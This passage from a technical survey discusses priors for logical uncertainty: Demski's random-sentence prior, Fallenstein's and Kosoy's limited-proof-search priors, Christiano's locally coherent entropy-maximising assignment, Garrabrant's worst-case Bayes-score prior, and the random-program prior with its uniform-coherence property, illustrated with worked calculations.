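Demski was not convinced that the prior has this problem. The instances of φ are logically independent, but the prior also gives weight to theories that connect them, such as the theory that φ holds for exactly the numbers not divisible by 10. That theory implies the 90 percent statement, because exactly 90% of the numbers from 1 to 10¹⁰⁰ are not divisible by 10, so learning the statement makes the theory more probable. Demski expected simple theories like this one to be much more probable than theories that settle a huge number of instances by separate coin flips, and he thought Hahn had looked at an unrepresentative part of the prior.

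Simple rules can produce roughly the right probability. For example, ten rules could each say that φ fails for exactly the numbers ending in a particular digit, with one rule for each digit. Nine of them make φ(c) true, whatever the last digit of c is, so φ(c) gets probability 0.9 if all ten have equal weight. If the rule for 0 is simpler and has twice the weight of each of the others, φ(c) gets 9/11, or about 0.82, when c ends in 0, and 10/11, or about 0.91, otherwise.

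The answer then depends on how much weight such rules carry after the prior is updated on the 90 percent statement. If they carry 90% and coin-flip runs carry 10%, a short instance has a probability of about 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86. With an even split, it has a probability of 0.7. Neither Demski nor Hahn calculated the actual proportions, but the rules may carry less weight than Demski hoped. Sentences such as φ(3) and φ(10) are shorter than the rule about divisibility by 10, so the process tends to settle many of them first. If it has settled 20 by fair coin flips, the rule is still consistent with all of them in only about one run in a million. The 90 percent statement, by contrast, stays consistent until about 10⁹⁹ instances have come out false.

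Demski's case is much stronger if the reasoner has also observed some values that fit the rule, since each such value doubles the odds of the rule relative to the hypothesis of fair coin flips.

It may also be right to treat numbers with short descriptions differently. A commenter who favoured simplicity priors gave the extreme case of a predicate that is false for a single number. If a simple rule might have picked out that number, 10⁹⁹ is more likely to be the exception than a number with a hundred random digits, so φ(10⁹⁹) should have a lower probability. The fourth criterion doesn't allow for this, so it is too strict for a predicate that may well follow a simple pattern, and is most convincing for one that doesn't.

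### Sequences without a pattern

The reply to Demski was about such a sequence. Suppose φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on come from a random source that makes each of them true with probability 0.9, or from a computation too complicated to predict. After many observations, the reasoner should be confident that about 90% of the next 10¹⁰⁰ instances are true. But no simple rule describes the observed values, so the reasoner can't assign the weight to simple rules. Does each unobserved instance then get probability 0.9, or do those with short descriptions get a probability closer to 0.5?

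Demski first answered that the prior can't do too badly on problems where Solomonoff's prior does well, since the two are not very different. The 2012 paper had conjectured a comparison of this kind but not proved it. The prior also contains theories that imply a frequency without specifying individual values. One such theory might say that φ(x) is true exactly when G(x) or H(x) is, and put no other constraint on the predicates G and H. If G(x) and H(x) are independent and each true with probability 1/2, φ(x) is true with probability 3/4, and more elaborate combinations come closer to 0.9.

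Under the random-sentence process, this works less well than it seems, because the process can draw φ(x) directly before it draws G(x) or H(x). Suppose the process draws only from these three sentences and their negations, all with equal weight. Drawing φ(x), G(x) or H(x) first makes φ(x) true, and drawing not-φ(x) first makes it false. If not-G(x) or not-H(x) comes first, φ(x) is true half the time. The probability of φ(x) is therefore (1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 1/2 + 1/2)/6 = 2/3, not 3/4. With k predicates, the same calculation gives k/(k + 1), so reaching 0.9 takes nine predicates.

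Such a theory also helps only with instances that the process draws after it. A sentence like φ(7) is shorter than the theory, so the process usually settles it earlier, by a fair coin flip, and the theory is consistent with either result. Demski conceded that the prior may still give simpler instances probabilities closer to 50%. *A problem with the modified Demski prior* later described a related failure of the random-program prior on flips of a biased coin, and suggested that a similar argument would apply to the original prior.

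### Two repairs

Hahn's note lists two possible repairs besides Christiano's idea of choosing the prior by maximising a quantity similar to entropy. Hahn considered neither polished enough to be a complete proposal.

The option Hahn considers more promising changes the statement the reasoner conditions on. "90% of the φ(i) are true" counts all instances equally, so the few with short descriptions hardly affect whether it is true. The replacement is "a φ(i) drawn at random according to μ is true with probability 90%", which counts each instance in proportion to its weight. Coherence then fixes the weighted average of the probabilities at 0.9. Instances that together carry more than a fifth of the weight can no longer all have probability 0.5, because the average would be below 0.9 even if all the others had probability 1.

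One difficulty is that the language cannot refer to μ, though Hahn thought one could add new symbols for it and extend the definition of coherence to cover them. Another difficulty is that the probabilities can have a weighted average of 0.9 without each being 0.9. If the process still flips fair coins in order of length, the shortest instances get probabilities of about 0.5 until they account for a fifth of the weight, and the rest get nearly 1.

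The other repair relies on compression. Unless the instances are independent fair coin flips, one can encode their truth values in a list of other sentences with a shorter total length. Suppose that exactly one of ten instances is false. If the process draws them one at a time, the first is true with probability 1/2, the second with probability 3/4 and the third with probability 7/8. If it instead draws one of the ten sentences "the false one is number k" with equal probability, each instance is true with probability 0.9. This description is also shorter, since ten separate truth values take ten bits and a choice among ten numbers takes about 3.3.

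The existing process would not produce that choice by itself, because φ(1) is shorter than any sentence specifying which instance is false. Hahn suggests choosing whole groups of sentences at once, or choosing sentences by their "mathematical expressivity" as well as their length, and hopes the problem will then "work itself out automatically".

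## Fallenstein, Christiano and Garrabrant: priors for limited proof search and priors found by optimisation

Hahn's repairs still build a theory by drawing sentences one after another. Some other proposals from the same period instead fix a finite set of sentences, run a program that searches for contradictions among them for a limited time, and choose probabilities consistent with the results. Fallenstein posted the first of these in 2012, the same year as Demski's paper.

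### Coin flips and a limited search

Fallenstein wanted a way to make decisions without complete proofs. The best-specified decision procedures of the time searched for a proof of what each option would lead to, and broke down if they found none. Gaifman's 2004 article suggested letting such a procedure weigh worlds that contain a contradiction it has not yet found. The definition has four steps:

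1. Let S be the set of all sentences of PA below some length.
2. Call any assignment of true or false to the sentences of S a world, whether or not it is consistent.
3. List the first N theorems of PA and discard every world that one of them refutes.
4. Give the remaining worlds equal probability. P(φ) is then the share of them in which φ is true.

Everything is finite, so a program could in principle compute P exactly. This doesn't conflict with the theorem in the first section, because P obeys the laws of logic only to the extent that the N theorems capture them. In practice no computer could do the calculation, since even 40 sentences have about a trillion worlds, and Fallenstein's limit on length was a tower of 3s more than seven trillion levels high. The purpose of defining P was to have something concrete to prove things about.

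If all the theorems of PA are true, none of them refutes the world that matches the facts of arithmetic, so step 3 never eliminates that world. No true sentence in S therefore gets probability 0, however long the search runs.

Vanessa Kosoy independently arrived at essentially the same prior and described it more simply in *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*. Her procedure tosses a fair coin for every sentence of the language to decide whether it is true or false. If the results contain a contradiction whose derivation has at most D symbols, it tosses all the coins again, and it repeats this until there is no such contradiction. P_D(φ) is the probability that φ is true in the final results. Only finitely many sentences are short enough to appear in such a contradiction, so a program can compute P_D by counting.

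A provable sentence has P_D = 1 once D is large enough to cover its proof, and a refutable one has P_D = 0 once D is large enough to cover its refutation. A sentence with more than D symbols has P_D = 1/2, even if it is just "0 = 1" repeated many times and joined by "and".

Between these extremes, the probabilities can move in either direction as the search continues. Take three sentences, A, B and "A implies B", and suppose that the program finds the contradictions among them one at a time:

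| Contradictions found | P(A) | P(A implies B) | P(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A and "A implies B" with not-B | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| also B with not-"A implies B" | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| also not-A with not-"A implies B" | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The first contradiction removes one of the eight worlds, a world in which B is false, so P(B) rises to 4/7. The second removes two worlds in which B is true, so P(B) drops to 2/5. The third brings it back to 1/2. These changes reflect only the order in which the program found the contradictions and are not evidence about B.

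### Whether the probabilities converge

Fallenstein considered two limits. If S stays fixed while the search runs on, the program eventually refutes every inconsistent world. There are only finitely many, so the probabilities stop changing at some point. Only the worlds consistent with PA remain, each with equal probability. Fallenstein didn't know whether these probabilities converge as S grows.

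The probabilities don't converge if S can grow in any order. The previous section described a law L whose probability falls to 1/1025 when ten of its instances join S. Adding other sentences can raise it. Suppose S gains only the ten conjunctions "L and p₁" to "L and p₁₀", where p₁ to p₁₀ are unrelated atomic sentences. If L is false, all ten conjunctions are false, which leaves one world. If L is true, each can be true or false, which leaves 1,024 worlds, so L has probability 1024/1025. If S gains ten instances, then twenty such conjunctions, then twenty more instances, and so on, the probability of L swings forever between less than 0.001 and more than 0.999.

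Kosoy's version avoids this freedom, because D alone determines which contradictions count. But it is still unclear whether P_D converges for sentences that the axioms leave undecided. A commenter on Kosoy's post argued that it doesn't. However far the search has gone, some sentence Z hasn't played any role yet. The contradiction between Z, "Z implies X" and not-X then removes a quarter of the worlds in which X is false and none of those in which X is true. If P(X) was 1/2, it jumps to 4/7. Such jumps never get smaller, so P(X) could settle only at 0 or 1.

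The reply was that X might be a new symbol that no axiom mentions. In that case, X and not-X are at least approximately interchangeable, so P(X) should stay near 1/2.

Neither argument settles the question. The contradiction between Z, "Z implies not-X" and X has the same number of symbols as the one in the first argument, so Kosoy's rule removes both at the same value of D and their effects cancel. Other pairs may not cancel, because replacing X by not-X usually makes a derivation a few symbols longer. The number of possible derivations grows exponentially with length, so derivations within a few symbols of the limit D can be a large share of all the contradictions found. An approximate symmetry between X and not-X may therefore not be enough.

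Kosoy also guessed that if PA proves every instance of a universal sentence, P_D of that sentence tends to 1. If so, P_D can't converge for every sentence. P_D exactly satisfies any fixed law of probability when D is large enough, so if it converged for every sentence, the limit would be coherent and approximable. By the argument about settled stages, every such prior gives some true Π1 sentence a probability well below 1, even though PA proves every instance of that sentence.

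Another comment describes a variant that does converge. The program decides the sentences in order of length, tossing a coin for each. Whenever it finds a contradiction, it reverses its decision on the latest sentence involved. It also needs a rule for when it refutes both options for a sentence. In that case the earlier decisions conflict, and the program has to reverse the latest of those used in the two refutations. The status of each sentence then eventually stops changing, as in Feferman's construction.

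The limit is coherent, but the order of the sentences matters greatly. If sentence number n is consistent with the axioms, the construction guarantees it a probability of only 2⁻ⁿ. A 20-bit sentence may be about the millionth on the list, so its guaranteed probability is about 2 to the power of minus a million. Under the random-sentence prior, it would be about 2⁻²⁰, or one in a million.

### Local coherence

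The calculation for Fallenstein's prior grows exponentially with the number of sentences. Christiano looked for a prior that a program could compute in a reasonable time, first at the December 2013 workshop and then in a 2014 report, *Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics*. According to the abstract MIRI published, the main technical difficulty was relaxing logical consistency enough for a limited reasoner while preserving useful inference and correct updating.

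Hahn gives the workshop's version of the relaxed conditions. The reasoner considers a finite set S that contains a trivially true sentence ⊤ and, along with every sentence, its negation. P then has to satisfy three conditions:

- P(⊤) = 1.
- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not-ψ), if all three of these sentences are in S.
- P(φ) = P(ψ), if φ and ψ are logically equivalent and S contains every sentence needed for a proof of this.

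This is local coherence, which constrains the reasoner only through sentences it is considering. Suppose S contains A, "A implies B", B and their negations, but no conjunctions. The reasoner may assign 0.9 to A, 0.9 to "A implies B" and 0.1 to B. Full coherence would require at least 0.8 for B, because A and "A implies B" are both true with probability at least 0.8. If S also contains the relevant conjunctions and the steps of the proof, the conditions force the reasoner to correct the mistake.

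The 2014 report seems to go further in the same direction. *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Logical Probabilities*, a post outlining the report's method, describes a weakened consistency condition that a program can check for any pair of sentences in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the sentences' length). For example, a sentence and its double negation must get the same probability. Eisenstat (2015), in *MIRIxUW workshop report*, calls the relation between such sentences trivial equivalence.

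### Choosing one assignment by its entropy

Many assignments are locally coherent, so the reasoner still needs a rule for choosing one. At the workshop, Christiano suggested the assignment that maximises a quantity similar to entropy, which measures how undecided a set of probabilities is. Hahn prints it as

Σ μ(φ) P(φ) log P(φ),

where the sum runs over the sentences in S and μ(φ) is the usual sentence weight. The formula lacks a minus sign. As printed, the sum is never positive and reaches its maximum of 0 when every sentence has probability 0 or 1, so maximising it would choose complete certainty. With the minus sign, the rule favours probabilities near 1/2.

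S contains each sentence along with its negation. If the two have equal weight, together they contribute μ(φ)H(P(φ)), where

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

is the binary entropy, which is largest at p = 1/2. A single unconstrained sentence therefore gets probability 1/2 whatever its weight. The weights matter only when logic prevents several sentences from all having probability 1/2.

Suppose that exactly one of A, B and C is true, and that A has twice the weight of B or C. Write a, b and c for their probabilities. The reasoner maximises 2H(a) + H(b) + H(c) subject to a + b + c = 1. By symmetry b = c = (1 − a)/2. At the maximum, moving a little probability from A to B must not change the total, which means that

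2 log((1 − a)/a) = log((1 − b)/b).

Substituting for b gives 2a³ − 2a² + 3a − 1 = 0. The solution is a ≈ 0.397, so the probabilities are about 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. With equal weights, all three would be 1/3.

A short sentence thus gets a higher probability than its rivals under this rule, but never more than 1/2. The rule pulls its probability towards 1/2 because the sentence's negation has the same weight.

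According to *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Logical Probabilities*, the 2014 report uses a related rule. It starts from a "pre-prior" that favours short sentences, and picks the consistent assignment with the lowest cross-entropy relative to it. In its usual form, the cross-entropy is −Σ μ(φ) log P(φ). What this does in the example depends on whether the sum includes the negations:

| Rule | P(A), equal weights | P(A), A twice as heavy | P(A), A ten times as heavy |
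|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted entropy | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Cross-entropy, with negations | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Random-sentence process, with negations | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Cross-entropy, without negations | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

The first three rules give almost the same answers, although one draws sentences at random and the other two solve an optimisation problem. The post describes a similar resemblance. If S contains only three sentences, exactly one of which is true, Demski's process takes the first one drawn as true, so the weights for drawing sentences act like Christiano's pre-prior. The post questions the pre-prior because it isn't clear what reason we have to think longer sentences are less likely to be true. The same doubt applies to Demski's weights. But the post also describes the pre-prior as essential for guaranteeing that the reasoner learns from examples.

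The resemblance also extends to the faults. Suppose the reasoner adopts the 90 percent statement from the previous section as an axiom. The weighted-entropy rule then reaches the required average mostly by adjusting the probabilities of the long instances, which have little weight, and leaves the short ones near 1/2.

### Why the calculation is feasible

Local coherence imposes linear equations on the probabilities, and weighted entropy is a concave function of those probabilities, so a program can climb towards the maximum from any starting point without getting stuck at a lower peak. Standard methods solve such problems in time polynomial in the number of sentences and conditions, whereas the number of worlds grows exponentially.

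Linear equations alone miss many connections between sentences, so the report also considers a stronger condition on pairs. *A tractable interpretable formulation of approximate conditioning for pairwise specified probability distributions*, a note that builds on this part of the report, explains that the reasoner stores P(φᵢ and φⱼ) for every pair of sentences. For 100 sentences, that is 5,050 numbers, compared with about 10³⁰ worlds.

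If these numbers come from a real probability distribution, they form a positive semidefinite matrix. That means that for any numbers c₁, …, cₙ,

Σ cᵢcⱼ P(φᵢ and φⱼ) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all i and j. To see why, give the reasoner cᵢ points for each φᵢ that is true. The sum is the expected square of the total score, which can't be negative. A program can check the condition quickly, and semidefinite programming, a standard technique, can optimise subject to it.

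The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose three sentences each have probability 1/2 and any two of them are both true with probability 1/8. Any two are then also both false with probability 1/8, so they agree with probability 1/4. These numbers satisfy the condition, and each pair is consistent on its own. But the expected number of agreeing pairs is 3/4, and it should be at least 1 because at least two of any three truth values are the same. So no probability distribution over the eight worlds has these pair probabilities.

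### Updating on an observation

Suppose the reasoner learns that φ₁ is true. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of φ₂ is P(φ₁ and φ₂)/P(φ₁), and the reasoner has stored both numbers. But the new probability of "φ₂ and φ₃" depends on the probability that all three sentences are true, which it hasn't stored. In principle, it could find the maximum-entropy distribution over all worlds that fits the stored pairs. This distribution is an Ising model, which physicists use to describe interacting magnets, and calculating with it is intractable in general.

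The report's solution is to treat the truth values as if they followed a multivariate normal distribution, the many-variable version of the bell curve, with mean zero and the stored matrix as its covariances. Relative entropy, which Hutter and colleagues also used, then gives a simple formula for how far one such matrix is from another, and the reasoner moves to the closest matrix in which φ₁ has probability 1. Relative entropy belongs to a family called Bregman divergences, and Eisenstat uses that term for the report's updating rule.

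The note on pairwise distributions points out that this rule disagrees with Bayes' rule even for single sentences, and the disagreement can be large. Let φ₁ and φ₂ be independent, each with probability 1/2, so that learning φ₁ should leave φ₂ at 1/2. If the only condition on the new matrix is that φ₁ has probability 1, the closest matrix gives φ₂ a probability of 0.625. It gives "φ₁ and φ₂" a probability of 0.5, although this should equal the probability of φ₂ now that φ₁ is certain. Adding conditions for such cases would remove some of these errors.

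The note proposes using the actual probabilities as the means of the normal distribution instead of zero. The probabilities of single sentences then follow Bayes' rule after one observation, but after two they can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Suppose each of three sentences has probability 1/3 and any two of them are almost never true together. Under the normal distribution, their truth values, counted as 1 or 0, then almost certainly add up to 1. If the reasoner learns that two of the sentences are true, it gives the third a "probability" of about −1, which keeps the total at 1. One can force the values back into the range from 0 to 1, but the result then depends on the order of the observations.

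### Theories as hidden structure

Besides the algorithm, Christiano also proposes in his abstract a view of mathematics in which a theory is latent structure behind physical observations. Latent structure is something that nobody observes directly but that explains a pattern in what people do observe. Arithmetic, for example, would explain why different calculators show the same result and why twelve rows of twelve stones always contain 144 stones. Observations could then be evidence about abstract mathematical facts.

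A calculator shows how this could work. Let C be the claim that a distant digit of π is 7, with a probability of 0.1. Suppose that a machine for computing the digit works with probability 0.99 and otherwise shows a random digit. It shows 7. If C is true, the probability of this was 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.991, and if C is false, it was 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. By Bayes' rule, the probability of C rises from 0.1 to

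0.1 × 0.991 / (0.1 × 0.991 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 0.991.

Most people would reason like this, but a prior that is coherent with respect to PA rules it out, because C already has probability 0 or 1 before anyone switches the machine on. A locally coherent prior allows it, as long as S doesn't contain the calculation. The example needs a sentence that connects the machine to arithmetic, such as "if the machine works, it shows the true digit". The reasoner can doubt that sentence too, and many correct results would make it more confident in both the machine and the theory. Hutter had suggested something similar in reply to Demski, but for an uncomputable prior.

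### Garrabrant's worst-case Bayes score

Scott Garrabrant proposed a prior that also solves an optimisation problem, but over the whole language and without relaxing coherence. It comes from a game against an adversary. The reasoner announces a probability for every sentence, and the adversary then chooses a model M of the axioms, which makes each sentence true or false. The reasoner's Bayes score is

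Bayes(M, P) = Σ μ(φ) log₂ P(φ) + Σ μ(φ) log₂(1 − P(φ)),

where the first sum runs over the sentences that are true in M and the second over those that are false, and the weights add up to 1. A perfect forecast would score 0, and giving every sentence probability 1/2 scores −1 in every model. Garrabrant's prior is the P whose lowest score over all models is as high as possible.

Garrabrant proved that there is exactly one such P. The proof of uniqueness is by contradiction. If two different functions were equally good, a third could be made by converting their probabilities for each sentence to odds, taking the geometric mean and converting back. For example, 0.2 and 0.8 become 0.5. If the sentence is true, the two original functions score log₂ 0.2 and log₂ 0.8, which average −1.32, while the new one scores log₂ 0.5 = −1. The same holds if it is false. The new function therefore scores higher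 than the average of the other two in every model, so they can't have been the best.

He also proved that P is coherent, using the fact that any incoherent function can be improved in all models at once. Suppose a reasoner gives both φ and not-φ a probability of 0.6, and the two sentences have the same weight μ. Whichever is true, the reasoner's score on them is μ(log₂ 0.6 + log₂ 0.4) ≈ −2.06μ. Changing both probabilities to 0.5 raises the score to −2μ. A coherent function can't be improved in this way, because its own probabilities get the best average score over the models it considers likely. Garrabrant therefore suggested measuring a function's incoherence by the largest improvement guaranteed in every model. This measure is useful for the estimates a program produces in practice, which are rarely coherent.

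This prior is the fully coherent version of Christiano's workshop idea. In the example with A, B and C, probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 give the same score whichever of the three is true, so the adversary has no reason to prefer one. In general, let Q be the coherent function with the highest weighted entropy. If the adversary draws the model at random from Q, no reasoner can expect a score above minus the entropy of Q. Announcing Q guarantees at least that score, because if Q did worse in some model, shifting a little probability towards that model would raise the entropy. Q is therefore Garrabrant's prior.

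### What happens as the set of sentences grows

For any finite S, both Fallenstein's prior and Christiano's depend on which sentences S contains, but weighting the sentences gives weighted entropy a limit as S grows. Under Hahn's conditions for local coherence, adding the remaining sentences of the language to any S, in any order, can add conditions but never remove one, and each law of coherence eventually applies. The total weight is finite, so the sentences still missing from S can affect the objective less and less. Only one coherent function has the highest weighted entropy, so the solutions for the finite sets converge to it.

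A program can solve each finite problem to any desired accuracy, so Garrabrant's prior is approximable. Christiano's workshop idea has the second of Hahn's four properties, a coherent limit that doesn't depend on the order. Fallenstein's prior counts every world equally, so adding a sentence of any length can change the odds of another by a factor of two. In his 2015 workshop report, Eisenstat also mentions that he has explained why priors closely related to Fallenstein's are dogmatic, and he conjectures that the original is too.

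A reasoner can't judge how good its current probabilities are just from knowing that they have limits. As with every coherent prior for PA, no program can compute in general how large S must be for the probabilities to be within a given distance of their limits. A version that checks only pairs may also keep impossible combinations, like the three sentences above, until S includes the relevant conjunctions.

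Garrabrant's prior is non-dogmatic, but the proof gives only a very weak lower bound on probabilities. Because the best P scores at least −1 in every model, a sentence φ that is true in some model must have probability at least 2^(−1/μ(φ)). For a 10-bit sentence this bound is 2⁻¹⁰²⁴, or about 10⁻³⁰⁸, whereas the bound for the random-sentence prior is about 1/1000. The actual probability may be much higher. Garrabrant found the prior's properties interesting, but considered it worse than the random-sentence prior and not nearly as good as the later variant that draws programs.

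## Drawing programs in place of sentences, and the trouble with a biased coin

The variant that Garrabrant preferred draws whole programs. Fallenstein, Demski and Garrabrant developed this random-program prior, also called the modified Demski prior, in 2014. Like Solomonoff's prior, it feeds random bits to a universal machine, but it reads the output as a list of sentences with a separator between them. The process is:

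1. Start with a base theory, such as PA, or with no axioms at all.
2. Feed the machine an endless string of coin flips and read off the list it prints, which may be finite or infinite.
3. If the whole list is consistent with everything kept so far, keep all of it. Otherwise discard all of it.
4. Go back to step 2, and never stop.

P(φ) is the probability that φ is ever added to the theory. If a program prints A and, a trillion steps later, a sentence that contradicts A, the process must discard both. Deciding whether to add A therefore requires determining everything the program will ever print, which takes a halting oracle.

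The prior is coherent for much the same reasons as the random-sentence prior. For every sentence φ there is a program that prints only φ, so the theory eventually settles every sentence. If that program has ℓ bits and φ is consistent with the base theory, then P(φ) is at least 2^(−ℓ), because the program may be the first one drawn.

### Infinite lists of axioms

*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* describes the "key advance" as giving positive probability to certain infinite lists of sentences that a program can print. One example is the axioms of PA, which include an induction axiom for every formula. No consistent finite set of sentences in the language of arithmetic implies all the induction axioms. So if the random-sentence process starts with an empty list, at every stage there is some induction axiom that the list does not yet imply, and the process may draw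 its negation. The random-program process can add all the axioms at once. If a 1,000-bit program prints them, the theory includes them all with probability at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

Whether this is an advantage depends on the language. In 1952 Stephen Kleene proved that a single sentence can replace an infinite list of axioms if it may use extra predicate symbols, and William Craig and Robert Vaught strengthened the result in 1958. According to Zach's *Finite Axiomatizability of Theories in the Predicate Calculus Using Additional Predicate Symbols*, this requires that a program can list the theory's theorems and, if the language has an equals sign, that the theory has only infinite models. PA meets both conditions.

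Zach also sketches the proof. The new symbols express a weak arithmetic with finitely many axioms, which is enough to describe sentences and say when they are true. One new predicate picks out the true sentences of the old language, another picks out the axioms of the original theory, and a final clause states that all of those axioms are true. The construction works within first-order logic. The philosopher Neil Tennant asked on a mailing list whether some theories would need higher-order logic, and Hazen (2001) replied that they would not.

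Demski's 2012 language has unlimited predicate symbols, so it contains such a sentence for PA. The random-sentence process can draw this sentence first, so it also gives the full list of PA's axioms a positive probability. The random-program prior can therefore have an advantage here only in a language without spare symbols, such as the language of arithmetic alone.

Drawing programs in place of sentences also does not make universal laws easier to establish. A program can print φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, along with the sentence "φ fails for some x". If the law does not follow from the base theory and the law's instances, this list is consistent with the base theory and predicts every instance as well as the law does. No number of instances then makes the law certain, just as under the random-sentence prior.

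Garrabrant faced a similar objection, that the original process could simply draw the sentence "everything program Q prints is true". *Why the Modified Demski Prior is Better than the Original* replies that the important difference is in the approximations. If Q prints only theorems, the final probabilities are the same under both priors, but the intermediate estimates can differ greatly.

### The computable approximation

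At stage t, the approximation builds a theory as follows:

1. Draw 2ᵗ random strings of bits and run the universal machine on each for 2ᵗ steps. This gives 2ᵗ finite lists of sentences.
2. Start with an empty theory, or with some axioms.
3. Take the lists in order. For each one, run a proof checker that looks for a contradiction between the list and the theory so far.
4. Add the whole list if the checker finds no contradiction, and discard it otherwise.

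In the 2015 version, the checker runs for 2↑↑t steps, a tower of t twos. That is 65,536 steps for t = 4 and 2^65,536 for t = 5. The program is far too slow to run in practice, but it is still computable without an oracle.

Garrabrant assumes three things about the checker:

- It eventually finds a contradiction in a fixed list if there is one, and never reports one that isn't there.
- When t is large, it has time to find every contradiction that depends only on words such as "and", "or" and "not". An example is the contradiction between A, B and "exactly one of A, B and C is true".
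- If it finds a contradiction when φ joins the theory, and also when not-φ does, then it finds one in the theory itself in the same amount of time.

Without the last property, the program could reject both φ and not-φ while still accepting the theory as consistent. In their 2016 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues build the property into the checker, which tries both φ and not-φ for every sentence φ up to a certain length and rejects a theory if both fail.

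A second program calculates the probability that this random process puts each sentence in the theory. The universal machine can read at most 2ᵗ bits in 2ᵗ steps, so there are only finitely many cases. At stage 5 there are 32 strings of 32 relevant bits each, or 2¹⁰²⁴ combinations. The program works through the combinations until the rest have a total probability below 2⁻ᵗ. For every sentence that gets into the theory with probability at least 2⁻ᵗ, it prints an estimate of that probability with an error of at most 2⁻ᵗ.

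The estimates converge to P(φ) for the same reason as in Demski's algorithm, and this convergence requires only the first assumption about the checker. The other two assumptions are used to prove a stronger property of the estimates themselves.

### Uniform coherence

To constrain the estimates before the program finds a proof, Garrabrant and colleagues impose conditions on whole lists of sentences. They call a list φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … quickly computable if some program prints φₙ within a time polynomial in n. As before, M_n(φ) is the estimate for φ at stage n. An approximation is uniformly coherent if it meets these conditions:

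1. M_n(⊥) tends to 0, where ⊥ is a contradiction such as "0 = 1".
2. If a list is quickly computable and each sentence on it provably implies the next, M_n(φₙ) converges.
3. If three lists are quickly computable and, for every n, the base theory proves the statement "exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true", then M_n(φₙ) + M_n(ψₙ) + M_n(χₙ) tends to 1.

The authors later renamed the property inductive coherence, and MIRI announced the paper under that name.

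For example, condition 3 applies to the three sentences "The number of primes below 2^(2ⁿ) leaves remainder r when divided by 3", for r = 0, 1 and 2. A program can write them down almost at once, and PA proves that exactly one is true, but for n = 10 the primes have up to 309 digits and nobody can count them. An approximation that merely converges could give each sentence a probability of 0.5 until it had finished counting. Under condition 3, the estimates at stage n must add up to nearly 1 once n is large, however long the counting would take. The condition doesn't fix the individual estimates, so 1/3 for each sentence is acceptable, and so are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01.

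Several other patterns follow from the same conditions:

- If φₙ is always a theorem, M_n(φₙ) tends to 1, even if the proofs grow far too quickly for the program to find them by stage n. To derive this, use ⊥ for both of the other lists in condition 3.
- If φₙ and ψₙ are provably equivalent for every n, the difference between their estimates tends to 0.
- If the sentences on a list exclude one another, M_n(φₙ) tends to 0. "2n is the smallest even number that violates Goldbach's conjecture" is an example.

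A list can also repeat a single sentence forever. Condition 2 then makes the estimates for that sentence converge, and the other conditions make the limits coherent. Uniform coherence therefore implies coherence in the limit.

The definition concerns the number of stages, not the running time of a stage. Garrabrant (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, had dropped the speed requirement for the lists nine days after proposing a first definition that included it. In the revised version, any program may print a list, and the sentence that matters at time t is the last one the program has finished printing by then. The approximation therefore has more time to reflect a pattern that takes longer to express. When Garrabrant posted this definition on 23 August, nobody knew whether any program could satisfy it.

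### Why the approximation is uniformly coherent

The answer came from discussions between Fallenstein, Garrabrant and Jessica Taylor, and *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* credits the proof mainly to Fallenstein. For condition 3 it runs as follows:

1. Let Q be a program that prints "exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true" for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Every sentence it prints is a theorem.
2. If Q takes 200 bits, a random string begins with it with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰. Stage 210 draws 2²¹⁰ strings, so about a thousand of them begin with Q. As n grows, the approximation almost certainly draws Q.
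3. It also almost certainly keeps Q's list. Theorems can conflict only with lists that are themselves inconsistent with the base theory, and the checker exposes those sooner or later. From then on the theory contains the n-th statement on Q's list, although the checker may not have found a proof of it.
4. Short programs print φₙ alone, not-φₙ alone, and likewise for ψₙ and χₙ. Each needs some fixed text plus a description of n, which takes about 2 log₂ n bits, so 2ⁿ draws almost certainly include all six.
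5. By the third assumption about the checker, the theory ends up with each of the three sentences or its negation. By the second assumption, it contains exactly one of the three, since anything else would contradict the statement from Q. The three probabilities therefore add up to nearly 1.

Condition 2 needs a different argument. If each sentence implies the next, then in any complete theory the sentences on the list are either all false or true from some point on. For each possible turning point, one program prints the list with the sentences before that point negated. A further program prints the list with every sentence negated. Exactly one of these programs prints only sentences that belong to the theory, and the approximation eventually keeps that program's list. The estimates therefore converge to 1 minus the probability that every sentence on the list is false.

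The proof fails for the random-sentence prior at step 3. The process that defines this prior can draw "not everything Q prints is true" before "everything Q prints is true". The negative sentence is consistent even though Q prints only theorems, because first-order logic allows Q to print a false sentence at some unnamed step beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. Once the process has kept the negative sentence, it must reject the positive one.

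The random-program process can keep the negative sentence too, but that doesn't block Q's list, because the sentence is consistent with every finite part of what Q prints. The resulting theory contains every sentence that Q actually prints, as well as the claim that Q prints a false one at some unspecified step. This is why drawing programs instead of sentences helps, even in a language with spare symbols. The argument shows only that this proof won't provide a uniformly coherent approximation to the random-sentence prior, and one may still exist.

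### A coin that lands True 30% of the time

Uniform coherence concerns patterns that PA can prove. Solomonoff's prior also learns frequencies in sequences that no program can predict exactly. In *A problem with the modified Demski prior* (2015), Demski argued that the modified prior, which draws programs in the same way, does not learn such frequencies.

A biased coin lands True 30% of the time. S(n) means that flip n lands True, and no axiom mentions the predicate S. Demski starts with the first program drawn, and considers only programs that print only sentences of the form S(n) or not-S(n). If the reasoner adds each result to the axioms as it comes in, a program survives only if every sentence it prints about past flips is correct.

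Some programs use their random input to make a claim about every flip, with True as the claim 30% of the time. If 300 of the first 1,000 flips land True, the proportion of these programs that get all of them right is

0.3³⁰⁰ × 0.7⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 2⁻⁸⁸¹.

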